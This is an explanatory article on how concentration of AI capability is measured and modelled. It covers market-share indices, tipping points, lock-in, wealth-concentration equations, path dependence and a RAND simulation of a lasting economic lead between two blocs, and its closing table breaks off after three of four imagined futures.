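# Concentration of AI capability: thresholds, regulatory brakes and the risk of lock-in

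## What concentration means and how it is measured

AI capability is concentrated when one or a few firms or governments control most of the strongest AI systems and the means to make and run them. Competition lawyers and economists have long studied concentration in oil, telephones and software, mostly because a dominant seller can raise prices or keep rivals out. A further worry with AI is that a lead may help its holder build the next, better system, and that the resulting income and influence may be very hard to take back. Researchers ask whether concentration reinforces itself beyond some threshold, how far taxation, public ownership and competition law could keep AI concentration below it, and how long a concentrated state would last. Most published threshold figures come from models or legal texts, not from observing an AI market pass a threshold.

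### What there is to concentrate

Anyone measuring concentration has to choose what to count. Options include model quality (how well the best systems do on hard tasks), computing power ("compute"), sales, and income (here, what AI earns its owners after costs).

These measures can give different results. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (a bank that serves central banks), Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) place OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier of model development but find that they have only a limited presence as sellers of computing power and cloud services. Both would therefore rank near the top by model quality but very low by cloud sales. Income can also differ from sales, since a developer with large sales may pay most of the money to whoever owns the chips.

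A handful of firms could also control the supply of AI models even if none of them leads on quality. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) sketches a future in which models become as interchangeable as barrels of crude oil but cost so much to produce that only very large companies can sell them. Gahntz treats who captures the value and how the market will be structured as separate open questions.

### The supply chain

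*Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) divides the industry into five layers. The bottom layer is specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia designs such chips, and companies such as TSMC manufacture them. The second layer is cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which rent out computing power from their data centres. The third supplies training data and the tools for preparing it. In the fourth, model developers use all of this to train foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks. In the fifth, application firms turn those models into chatbots, coding assistants and other products.

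Economists expect large firms in this chain for two reasons. First, building a chip plant or training a model requires a large investment before the first sale, after which the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. Second, a firm in one layer can use its position there to gain an advantage in another. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a loop in which control of computing power and data helps a company make better models, whose users then generate data for the next ones. But they caution that additional data may bring diminishing returns in some uses.

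### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

The standard yardstick is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, one squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* describes a measure that ranges from close to zero, where many firms of similar size compete, to 10,000 (100²), where one firm has the whole market.

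If four firms have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squared shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and their sum, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), is 3,000. Four equal firms would give 2,500, so the extra 500 points reflect the unequal sizes. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same HHI, here about 3.3.

Now let the two smallest firms merge. The new firm has 30 percent and contributes 900 points, where its two parents together contributed 500, so the index rises by 400 to 3,400. In general a merger of firms with shares a and b adds 2ab, because (a + b)² is larger than a² + b² by exactly that amount. Here it is 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. A merger of the two largest firms would add 2 × 40 × 30 = 2,400, which shows how heavily the squaring weights big firms. (The shortcut assumes that the merged firm keeps every customer of both, which it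 may not.)

The HHI can be calculated from shares of anything. Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, use it to measure how evenly the market value of a country's AI firms is spread across the five supply-chain layers. They write shares as fractions and subtract the index from one. A country with all its value in a single layer scores 0, and a perfectly even spread scores 0.8, since five shares of 0.2 have squares that add up to 0.2. An HHI for "AI" therefore means little unless one knows which shares were used, because the same industry could have a high index for compute and a low one for applications.

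### What the index leaves out

The largest difficulty is deciding where the market ends. Suppose the four firms above sell access to closed models, while customers run ten open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) on their own machines. Suppose also that the ten open models together do as much work as the four firms' models, split equally among the ten. If an authority counts them all in the same market, each firm's share halves. The four firms then contribute 750 points to the index, and the ten open models, at 5 percent each, contribute 250. The index falls from 3,000 to 1,000 even though no firm has lost a customer.

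Real data make the choice of measure harder. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines four measures: turnover, the volume of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), downloads and web traffic. These might disagree, because a free download produces no turnover for the developer, a download count is the same whether the user runs the model once or a million times, and website traffic leaves out businesses that reach a model through their own software. Thomas argues that where no one can measure shares across the whole market, the usual steps (drawing the market's borders, calculating shares, then assessing power) merge into a single analysis of competition, and calls for more empirical work, especially surveys. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines*, American merger officials may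 use a rougher method when shares are hard to establish and simply count the significant competitors.

The HHI also does not measure how easily rivals can enter a market. A firm with 70 percent of a market that any competent rival could join next month is in a weaker position than one with 40 percent of a market with high barriers to entry, but the HHI ranks them the other way round. Competition agencies recognise this, and the International Competition Network's *Topics on Assessment of Dominance in Digital Markets* (2024) treats barriers to entry and expansion separately from market shares. Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, their introduction to a *Network Law Review* collection on measuring digital competition, add that digital products change every few months, so today's market share may be a poor guide to next year.

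Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, argues that market shares can change abruptly where services are free, switching is easy and people use several at once. The paper's advice is that courts should require higher shares than usual before inferring market power, insist that the shares be durable, and look for other evidence linking them to power. This seems sound for products that customers can easily drop, but it applies less well down the supply chain, where switching is expensive. Early turnover among leaders is also less reassuring than it looks. Frost and colleagues cite research by Beraja and Buera on innovative industries, in which fierce early competition gives way to a wave of exits and a more concentrated industry. Rapid shifts in share could therefore reflect that early phase rather than lasting competition.

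Unreleased models are another gap, because an index built on sales, downloads or web traffic gives them zero weight. This hardly matters for consumer prices, but it matters a great deal for concentration of capability, because a developer could use an unreleased model for its own research or strategy. Frost and colleagues do separate what firms sell from what they build only for internal use, but they classify firms by supply-chain layer and count a firm that does both in one layer as a seller. Their method can therefore show that a company makes chips for itself, but not that its best model is much better than the one it sells.

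Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, part of the same *Network Law Review* collection of November 2026, proposes a dashboard in place of a single number. It has six indices:

- market power
- entry and scaling
- innovation
- market mobility
- switching
- access to strategic inputs

Aoki lets the weights on the indices differ between technologies and change over time. Most of the indices address the complaint about entry, and the one for strategic inputs covers the lower layers of the supply chain, which an HHI for model sales would ignore. No index covers unreleased models directly, though a good measure of innovation might capture some of them. Choosing the weights requires judgement, so two officials could reach opposite verdicts from identical data, whereas the same market shares always give the same HHI. That consistency is probably one reason lawmakers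 keep using the older measure.

### Three uses of the word "threshold"

Writers on AI concentration use "threshold" for three quite different things, and a figure for one is easily taken for another.

A *tipping point* is a value of a share or some other parameter beyond which a lead grows by itself. If a market had its tipping point at a 60 percent share, a firm at 58 percent would drift back towards its rivals, and a firm at 62 percent would pull further ahead without inventing anything new. *When Are Internet Platforms “Winner Take All”?* (Hovenkamp, 2026) quotes a similar idea from the European Commission's September 2026 guidelines on dominant firms. The Commission defines "winner-takes-all" dynamics as a combination of features, such as economies of scale, network effects (a service gains value as more people use it) and switching costs, that make markets "prone to the emergence of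 a dominant undertaking" in the medium to long run. The definition gives no numerical threshold. A self-reinforcing lead does not have to end in monopoly. In a winner-take-most contest, a small lead brings the leader most of the market or the gains, but rivals survive.

A *legal trigger* is a number set by lawmakers or agencies. Crossing it imposes a duty, creates a presumption or prompts a review. American agencies, for example, presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 HHI points and leaves the market above 1,800. They can change these numbers when they revise their guidelines, as they did in 2010 and 2023. Such a revision does not change the market itself, and an HHI of 1,801 does not by itself mean that a market is about to tip.

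A *funding threshold* is the level of AI productivity at which taxed or publicly owned AI income could pay for a given transfer, such as a basic income. Suppose the transfer costs 2 trillion dollars a year and the public receives 20 percent of the capital income that AI generates, a proportion known as public capture. AI must then generate 10 trillion dollars of such income a year. At 40 percent capture, 5 trillion would be enough. A country could pass this threshold whether it has one AI company or many.

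### Lock-in, of whom and of what

"Lock-in" also needs a careful definition, one that specifies who or what is locked in. The term describes a state that persists because leaving it has become very difficult or impossible.

Lock-in ordinarily refers to customers, who may prefer a rival's service but stay because moving would cost more than it gains. Gambacorta and Shreeti point to the fees that cloud providers charge for moving data out ("egress fees") and to proprietary software that does not run elsewhere. Lock-in of a technology is broader. An industry can settle on one programming platform or chip design because all the tools are built for it and the staff are trained on it. It may stay there even if several competing firms supply the technology and no customer is bound by a contract. Lock-in of a political order is the far larger claim that those who hold power can use AI, or the wealth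 it brings, to prevent anyone from removing them.

Evidence for one of these is poor evidence for the others. High egress fees show that some businesses will find it expensive to change supplier, but not that a government or company could entrench itself for generations, and a regulator could cap the fees next year. All three tend to show hysteresis, meaning that undoing a change takes more effort than preventing it would have taken. A rule that keeps data portable from the beginning may cost little, while moving thousands of companies off a closed system ten years later may need subsidies, court orders and a lot of time.

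### Brakes and redistribution

Governments can respond to concentration in two ways, which political debate often conflates. One is a regulatory brake, which weakens the process by which a lead turns into a larger lead. Merger control is a brake because it stops a leader from buying its challengers, and compulsory access to an essential input is another. Other brakes include data sharing and lower switching costs in cloud computing, which Gambacorta and Shreeti recommend, and fair access to computing power and common technical standards, which Frost and colleagues add.

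Redistribution moves income or ownership away from those who gain most, through taxes, transfers or public shareholdings. If a company earns 100 billion dollars from AI and pays 30 billion of it into a fund for citizens, the citizens are better off, but the company still has the best model, the most chips and the same customers. The fund also has a stake in the company's continued success. Conversely, a brake could split the market among six firms whose shareholders are all rich, and leave everybody else with nothing.

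Policies that redistribute a leading company's income can also limit its power. A tax heavy enough to cut what the company can reinvest also slows its growth, and if the state holds voting shares, it gains some say over what the company does, which non-voting shares would not give it. The useful test for any proposal is whether it would affect the company's lead in the following year, and not just its current income.

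### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A mathematical model can prove that a tipping point exists under stated assumptions and show what moves it, but it cannot show whether the real economy meets those assumptions. Simulations follow more variables over time and are useful for finding which assumption drives a result, but they also cannot show whether their assumptions hold in the real economy.

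Market data are valuable because they are real-world observations. They can show whether leaders keep their positions and whether gaps widen, but only for products that someone sells or counts. A few years of rising shares also look much the same whether a market is tipping toward one dominant firm or a firm is doing well temporarily. Fiscal calculations show how much AI income a given transfer would require, but not whether any government could collect it. The text of a law establishes what happens at a given threshold, but can't establish whether legislators set it at the right level.

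The best evidence on the effect of brakes comes from experiments and from past cases in which authorities weakened a dominant firm, because researchers can compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The past cases are limited as evidence because an AI developer differs from a telephone network or a search engine. Researchers cannot directly observe whether concentration would be permanent. They can only argue that a route to a lasting order is coherent, or identify the step where it fails, and how much confidence these arguments deserve depends on how many steps must hold at once.

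## Mathematical models in which concentration tips at a threshold

A single equation can produce a tipping point, and one of the simplest examples comes from research on household wealth. In *ODE models of wealth concentration and taxation*, Boghosian and Börgers (2023) asked when a small group of very rich people comes to hold a large share of a country's wealth, and what tax would prevent it. (An ODE, or ordinary differential equation, describes how fast something changes.) Their equation combines an advantage that grows with size and a policy that counteracts it, and the same combination is at issue with AI companies.

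### A tax on holdings

Let w be the fraction of all wealth that the dominant group holds, which leaves 1 − w for everyone else. In any short period the group acquires some of what it does not yet own. It does this better the richer it is, since it can hire more lobbyists and better lawyers and afford investments that are riskier but pay more. Boghosian and Börgers therefore set the rate of acquisition at g times w, where g measures the advantage that size brings. Meanwhile the government takes a fraction r of the group's holdings, which goes to everyone else. The share then changes at the speed

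dw/dt = gw(1 − w) − rw

The share stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. Factoring out w gives w × [g(1 − w) − r] = 0, so either w = 0 or w = 1 − r/g.

Which of the two the group ends up at depends on whether r is below or above the threshold, r = g. Suppose g = 0.5 and r = 0.3 a year. A group with almost nothing gains 50 cents a year for every dollar it holds and pays 30 cents in tax, so it grows. Its gain per dollar falls as it grows, because there is less left to acquire. At a share of 40 percent the gain is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 cents per dollar, which the tax exactly cancels, and above 40 percent the group shrinks. It therefore settles at 40 percent from any starting share above zero. If r is above 0.5, even a tiny group pays more than it gains, and its share falls to zero.

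Just past this threshold, the dominant group stays small. Its share would settle at 2 percent with r at 0.49 and at 10 percent with r at 0.45. Growth would also be slow. With r at 0.3, a group that starts with 1 percent needs about 18 years to reach 20 percent. A government that had let r fall could raise it again, and the group would shrink. The threshold depends on the balance between r and g, and there is no share beyond which the group is safe.

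Redistribution raises r, and a regulatory brake lowers g. Boghosian and Börgers mention limits on lobbying as one such brake. Since the final share depends only on the ratio r/g, either raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 or cutting g from 0.5 to 0.3 would be just enough to prevent dominance.

### Taxing gains, and taxing the largest more

A tax on gains alone behaves quite differently. If the government takes a fraction θ of whatever the group acquires and leaves its existing holdings untouched, the equation becomes

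dw/dt = (1 − θ)gw(1 − w)

As long as θ is below 100 percent, the right-hand side is positive for every share between zero and one, so the group's share keeps growing until it has everything. With g = 0.5 and no tax, a group with 5 percent of all wealth needs about 6 years to reach half. A 50 percent tax on gains stretches this to 12 years and a 90 percent tax to 59. The delay could be useful if something else changed in the meantime, but nothing else in the model does. This result should worry anyone who hopes to contain concentration with ordinary taxes on profits, but it assumes that only tax erodes a lead, which is probably false for AI companies.

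A progressive tax on holdings, whose rate rises with the group's share, has the same threshold as a flat tax at the same starting rate. The threshold depends on whether a very small group can grow, and a very small group pays only the starting rate. But the progressive tax lowers the share at which the group settles. Suppose the rate is 0.3(1 + w), so that a group with everything would pay 0.6. With g still at 0.5, the group settles where 0.5(1 − w) = 0.3(1 + w), which is at 25 percent, compared with 40 percent under the flat tax.

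### Why timing can matter

Boghosian and Börgers concede that it "seems a bit arbitrary" to make the rate of acquisition proportional to w, and invite students to try gw² instead:

dw/dt = gw²(1 − w) − rw

With this change, a small group gains almost nothing per dollar it holds, whereas in the first equation it gains the most. The gain per dollar is now gw(1 − w), which is near zero when w is small and largest when the group has half of everything. An industry might behave like this if only very large companies could afford the investments with the highest returns.

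The resting points, apart from zero, are now where w(1 − w) = r/g. With g = 1 and r = 0.16, they are 20 percent and 80 percent. A group at 15 percent gains 0.15 × 0.85, or about 13 cents per dollar, and pays 16 cents, so it shrinks and eventually disappears. A group at 25 percent gains about 19 cents per dollar and still pays 16, so it grows until it reaches 80 percent. Two countries with identical laws could therefore end up in different states because one began with a somewhat larger dominant group.

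Raising the tax after the group has become dominant achieves surprisingly little at first:

| Tax rate r (with g = 1) | A group below this share dies out | A group above it settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11% | 89% |
| 0.16 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 28% | 72% |
| 0.24 | 40% | 60% |
| above 0.25 | any share | no dominant group |

Raising the tax by half, from 0.16 to 0.24, reduces the dominant group's share from 80 percent to 60 percent. A further small increase past 0.25 eliminates the group, because the gain per dollar can never exceed g/4. The government must keep the higher rate until the share falls below 20 percent. If it returns to 0.16 when the share is still 25 percent, the share climbs back to 80 percent.

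The tax that would have kept a small group small is too weak to remove a large one, an effect called hysteresis. A government that acted when the group had reached 25 percent would have needed a tax rate of only about 0.19. The same is true of a brake. With r at 0.16, cutting g by 15 percent is enough to turn back a group at 25 percent, but a group settled at 80 percent disappears only if g falls by more than 36 percent.

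A higher tax rate also shortens the time the tax must last. At r = 0.26, just over the limit, the group's share would take 53 years to fall from 80 percent to 20, because its gains almost match the tax for most of that decline. At r = 0.5, it would take 5 years. Few governments could keep up an unpopular tax on the richest people for half a century, so a rate just over the limit may be useless in practice.

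A progressive tax also helps more here than in the first equation. If the rate is 0.16(1 + 1.5w), rising from 0.16 to 0.40 for a group that owns everything, the gain per dollar is below the tax at every share. The state in which the group holds 80 percent then no longer exists, although small groups still pay close to the old rate.

### The yard-sale model behind the equation

Boghosian and Börgers offer only plausibility arguments for the first equation, but *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang, 2016) had already derived it from a model of individual trades. In this "yard-sale" model, people trade in random pairs, and wealth changes hands when one of them pays too much or sells too cheaply. A coin flip decides who gains, and the amount is a fixed fraction of the *poorer* person's wealth.

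Repeated trades decided by fair coin flips concentrate wealth until one person has all of it. Suppose a person with 100 dollars trades with one who has 1,000, and the stake is 20 percent of the poorer person's wealth. If the poorer person wins and then loses, their 100 dollars become 120 and then 96. If they lose first, they have 80 and then 96. Either way, 4 dollars move from the poorer person to the richer one. The average gain from each flip is zero, but that average includes a few people with long winning streaks, and the typical poorer trader loses wealth. The richer trader stakes a much smaller share of their wealth each time, so they can survive a longer run of losses.

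This result depends on the rule for the stakes. If the loser always pays a fraction of their own wealth, the distribution stabilizes, because rich people then risk far more in each trade (*On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, 2025).

Redistribution can stabilise the yard-sale economy. Under a flat tax, everybody pays the same fraction of their wealth and gets back an equal amount per head, so money flows from the rich to the rest. The modellers then add wealth-attained advantage, a bias in the coin toss that favours the richer trader. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) describes this bias as a net tax on everyone outside the oligarchy, and the critical point as the point where the flow from poor to rich overtakes the reverse flow. Past that point, a single person or a vanishingly small group holds a share of total wealth equal to 1 − τ/ζ, where τ is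 the tax rate on the very richest and ζ is the strength of the bias. These are the r and g of the simple equation.

Knowing that the rich have an advantage is not enough to predict whether concentration sets in gradually or suddenly, because that depends on the form of the bias. In *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2018), the bias grows in proportion to the difference in wealth between the two traders, and the oligarch's share rises gradually from zero at the critical point. Moukarzel and colleagues had earlier given the richer trader a fixed edge, however small the difference in wealth, and found a sudden jump to a state in which one person owns everything.

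### Regressive taxes and entrenched wealth

Another model produces both a jump and hysteresis, depending on who pays a tax. In *Phase Transitions in Economic Inequality*, Giordano, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 people who do not trade in pairs. At every step, the government taxes everyone with positive wealth. The poorest person then loses all their wealth and receives a new, random amount that on average equals the revenue. One parameter, γ, sets the size of the tax, so that at γ = 2 each step collects as much as the average person owns. Another sets how the tax is shared, ranging from an equal payment per head (strongly regressive), through a proportional tax, to a progressive one.

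Under a regressive tax, some people become "never-poor", meaning they never sink to the bottom and so never lose their wealth in a replacement. One or a few of them can accumulate a large part of the total. To test for hysteresis, Giordano and colleagues used the per-head tax and raised γ in small steps, starting each run where the last had ended. The unequal state survived until γ reached about 2.8. They then lowered γ, and the equal state survived down to about 1.5. Between these two values, the same tax can produce a society with or without an entrenched elite, depending on the starting state. They found no jump and no hysteresis under proportional and progressive taxes.

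The overlap between the two states was widest for moderately regressive taxes, under which a person 100 times richer than another pays around six times as much tax. A tax can be regressive in practice even if the law is not, for instance if the largest companies are best at avoiding it.

Boghosian and Börgers also looked at regressive taxes, assuming that a powerful group uses its influence to lower its own rate. If the rate falls in proportion to 1 − w, the old threshold of r = g remains and no hysteresis appears, but a group whose starting rate is below g ends up with everything. Hysteresis appears if the rate falls faster, in proportion to (1 − w)². With g = 0.5 and a starting rate of 0.625, which would be ample under a flat tax, a group below 20 percent dies out and a group above 20 percent takes everything. Eliminating a group that had already reached 90 percent would require a starting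 rate eight times as high. It therefore seems that regressive taxation can, but need not, cause hysteresis, and that the danger lies in a rate that falls steeply as the taxpayer gains power.

The details of the 2026 simulation deserve little weight. The replaced person's old wealth vanishes, so total wealth usually shrinks, and the program compensates by rescaling everybody's holdings, which lifts the never-poor further. Giordano and colleagues say that the model does not realistically represent any actual policy, and they leave comparisons with real fiscal indicators and with a universal basic income for future work.

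### How an early lead locks in a technology

In the wealth models, the dominant group gets ahead by acquiring what others own. A technology can also get ahead because each new user makes it more attractive to the next. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how early chance events can then decide the outcome. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), models two technologies, A and B, that compete for adopters who arrive in random order. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter makes one permanent choice, and each technology improves as more people adopt it.

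Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example. For people who prefer technology A, A is initially worth 10 and B is worth 8. For people who prefer B, the values are reversed. Every ten adoptions add 1 to a technology's value for everybody. At first each person picks their favourite. But if A has 80 adopters and B has fewer than 60, A's larger following outweighs the preference for B, and everybody chooses A from then on.

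The tipping point in this example is a lead of more than 20 adopters, whatever the size of the market. Until then, the lead moves at random, like a tally of coin flips, and it takes an average of 441 adopters for one side to get 21 ahead. If the split were then 231 to 210, the leader would have 52 percent of the market and the HHI would be 5,011, compared with 5,000 for two equal firms. A competition authority that watched market shares would see a healthy rivalry even though the outcome was already settled.

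A small early lead improves a technology's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. If A had been 10 adopters ahead, its chance of winning would have been 74 percent. The winner does not have to be superior, since neither technology in this example is better for everyone.

Delay makes policy harder here too. When A's lead has just reached 21, a subsidy slightly above 0.1 per adopter would keep people who naturally prefer B choosing it. After another 100 adoptions of A, they would need a subsidy of more than 10. Arthur concludes that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily shift a market in this state.

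Arthur also built a case in which everyone ends up worse off. Technology A is again worth 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first adopter chooses A because it is worth more. Each adoption makes A better still, so everyone after chooses it too. After 90 adoptions they get 19 from A, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it instead.

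### The dispute over inferior lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that anyone who foresaw this would have a good reason to prevent it. If a company owned B, it could sell B below cost at first. In Arthur's example, it would have to compensate the first customer for a difference of 6 and each later customer for slightly less, through the twentieth, for a total of about 63. Once 90 customers had adopted B, it would be worth 21 more to each new customer than A would be with no adopters, and the company could recover its outlay from a handful of them. Arthur's result depends on nobody owning or promoting the technologies.

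Puffert recounts that Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first, history decides the outcome, but no better one was available. In the second, the outcome looks bad in hindsight, but nobody could have known, or changing it would cost more than it is worth. In the third, people could have corrected a mistake at a profit and did not. Liebowitz and Margolis counted only the third as a market failure, and maintained that nobody had documented a case. An encyclopedia text hosted by FindLaw reserves the term "lock-in" for inferior outcomes.

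The most famous example was the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it won because typing schools happened to teach it first, and that it then shut out the superior Dvorak keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for Dvorak's great superiority came from dubious experiments. The studies they preferred put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most, too little to justify retraining typists. Their criticism weakens the claim that QWERTY was an expensive mistake more than the claim that early events determined which keyboard won, since they never answered David's argument about the typing schools, according to Puffert.

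The replies mostly address a different question. David called the idea of third-degree path dependence incoherent. Puffert argues that in the cases that interest historians, such as the railways, nobody had enough foresight to steer towards the best result. More than half of the world's routes use a track width that George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, although most engineers have since favoured a broader one. The width persists because new track has to fit old trains and neighbouring lines.

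Puffert also points out that path dependence can decide who wins and who loses even if the winning product is perfectly good, which the three degrees don't account for. This point matters more for AI, where customers of a dominant company might have no complaint about quality. The concern would be that early luck had given that company a very large income and a great deal of influence.

The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe could make this concern more serious. AI companies own and promote their models, so they can sell below cost to win early users. The best technology should win this competition if every company can borrow against its future success, but otherwise the company with the most money may win. The theory of tipping markets has also influenced the people it describes. Silicon Valley had embraced it by the 1990s, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*,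 and a company that expects the market to tip has a strong reason to spend heavily on an early lead.

### Applying the models to AI companies

The wealth models describe households in a closed economy with no births, deaths, production or consumption. AI companies operate in a growing industry where newcomers can enter and rivals copy one another. Some of these differences matter less than they seem, but others change the conclusions.

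Assuming a fixed total is fairly harmless. Suppose the leading company's computing power grows at a rate a and its rivals' at a lower rate b. The leader's share of the total, w, then changes at the rate (a − b)w(1 − w), which is the first equation without the tax. In a growing industry, g is therefore the part of the difference between the leader's growth rate and its rivals' that is due to size.

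Where the tax money goes matters far more. In the wealth models it goes to the people with whom the dominant group competes. With g = 0.5 again and a tax of 0.3 on the leader's computing power or the capital behind it, the leader settles at 40 percent, as before, if the government gives the proceeds to rival developers. If the money goes to households, the rivals gain nothing from it. The leader's growth advantage falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and it still ends up with the entire market, only more slowly. And if the rivals pay the same tax, the advantage stays at 0.5 and the tax doesn't change the leader's share. A levy on all AI companies to fund a basic income could therefore leave concentration unchanged.

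Rivals erode the leader's share, much as the tax does, when they copy its methods or take its customers. If this erosion happens at rate d, the leader fails to become dominant when r + d is greater than g, and no tax is needed when d alone is greater than g. Erosion also makes it possible for a tax on gains to prevent dominance. With g = 0.5 and d = 0.1, that tax would have to exceed 80 percent to push the leader's after-tax advantage below the rate at which rivals catch up. A lower tax would still reduce the share at which the leader settled. A policy that slows copying lowers d and so makes concentration more likely.

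Nobody has measured g or r for AI companies. Doing so would require choosing which share w stands for and knowing the form of the advantage, which determines whether timing matters. The difference in growth rates is constant in the first equation but grows in proportion to the leader's share in the gw² variant. In principle, data could distinguish the two, but only if they covered a leader over a wide range of shares and separated the effect of size from that of good management or luck. RAND, an American research organisation, has derived its own stability conditions for a lead in advanced AI, but from simulations.

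In Arthur's model, adopters choose once and never switch, so the model probably fits chips and cloud services, where switching is expensive, better than it fits chatbots.

### Rules for economies of AI agents

Some designers have nevertheless begun to write progressive taxes and concentration limits into rules for AI systems. These rules apply to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks and trade with one another), not to the companies that develop the models. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, March 2026), a working paper from the NetX Foundation, proposes a blockchain-based economy in which groups of agents act as businesses. To keep any group from dominating, the proposal would tax concentrated market share progressively and require intervention when the HHI passed certain levels.

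Ruan acknowledges that the tax rates have no analytical justification and that the HHI levels do not account for how much harm a given degree of concentration does. Nobody has weighed the economic cost of the taxes against the benefit of preventing a monopoly. Several large businesses acting together could also get round penalties that apply to each of them separately. Until further work fills these gaps, Ruan writes, the scheme is "a stated intention rather than an enforceable economic institution". Ruan proposes deriving the tax from the harm that additional concentration causes and setting the HHI levels where the expected benefit of intervening exceeds its cost, but both would require an estimate of harm that does not yet exist.

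A small economy of this kind has been running since October 2026. In *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, Lei and Lei (2026) studied a platform where 22 AI agents earn credits by contributing reasoning steps to shared problems. A progressive tax takes 25 percent of an agent's first 200 credits each day, 50 percent of the next 200 and 75 percent of anything above that. Within six days the top four agents' share of activity fell from 97.2 percent to 49.4 percent.

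The evidence does not show that the tax caused this shift. The platform had just made its tax milder, replacing a schedule whose top rate was 98 percent. Two days later it changed the rewards for several kinds of contribution and the way the agents choose what to do. Lei and Lei, one of whom created the platform, say they cannot separate the effects of these changes. Much of the activity also moved only a short way down the ranking, since the top ten agents still accounted for at least 92 percent of it. The published rules were also unreliable, because they still listed the old rewards days after the platform had changed them in its code.

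## Simulations of a lasting lead in advanced AI

The equations so far follow a single quantity, such as a leader's share, but a lead in AI has several parts that may not rise or fall together. A country may have the best models but too few data centres to run them, or plenty of chips but few businesses that use them. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), tracks these parts separately and simulates how they affect one another over 20 years. It models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a human can.

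The title adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. A decisive economic advantage requires much less. It exists when feedback keeps widening the leader's economic lead, so that the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. This depends on whether the gap is growing rather than on its current size, so a leader ten times as rich as its rival does not have the advantage if the rival is catching up.

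### Two blocs and four gaps

Sytsma models four gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how productive their AI and other methods are. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how much work AI does across each economy. The hardware gap, h, covers the chips, data centres and energy for running AI, and the capital gap, k, covers all other machines and buildings. Each gap is a logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much.

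The income gap, y, combines them:

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

The 0.3 is capital's usual share of income. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good and its deployment makes its labour twice as effective. If capital adjusts fast, investment soon raises k to x + z, and the leader is four times as rich. If capital adjusts slowly, the leader is at first only 2.6 times as rich, and the rest of the gap opens over many years.

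Three equations describe how the other gaps change (λx, λz and λh are single symbols):

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which fades after a set period. From then on, the gaps drive one another. In the technology equation, λx sets how the size of the technology gap affects its growth. If λx is negative, copying closes the gap, and a value of −0.14 halves it about every five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, which widens the gap further. The coefficient β measures learning from use. It multiplies the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps, because developers learn only from AI that is running.

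Better technology also encourages wider use at a rate ρ, while the follower catches up in adoption at a rate set by λz. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware allows, τ holds deployment back. The hardware gap grows at a rate μ as the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, and closes at a rate set by λh as the follower builds its own.

These links form two loops. In the "development flywheel", use improves the technology, which leads to more use. In the "hardware moat", income pays for hardware, hardware allows more use, use improves the technology, and better technology raises income.

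### When a lead grows by itself

Suppose hardware is plentiful and λx is negative. A constant technology gap x would sustain a deployment gap of ρx/|λz|. That deployment gap would in turn sustain a technology gap of βρx/(λxλz). If this is larger than the x at the start, the lead grows each time round the loop. The lead therefore diverges when

βρ > λxλz

When hardware is scarce, deployment can't run ahead of it, and the loop has to go through income and investment. If capital adjusts fast, the lead diverges when

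βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here μ also appears on the right-hand side because extra hardware raises income, which buys more hardware and partly offsets the follower's catching up. Neither ρ nor λz appears, and businesses' eagerness to adopt AI makes no difference if no hardware is left to run it on.

Slow capital delays the income gap but does not change the test that applies when hardware is plentiful. If capital is slow and hardware is scarce, stability depends on several conditions at once rather than on a single inequality.

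Sytsma illustrates the model with four imagined futures. Putting their values into the two tests gives:

| Future | Hardware plentiful: βρ against λxλz | Hardware scarce: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, lead shrinks | 0.0005 < 0.06, lead shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, lead grows | 0.010 < 0.015, lead shrinks |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, lead grows | 0.09 > 0.02, lead grows |
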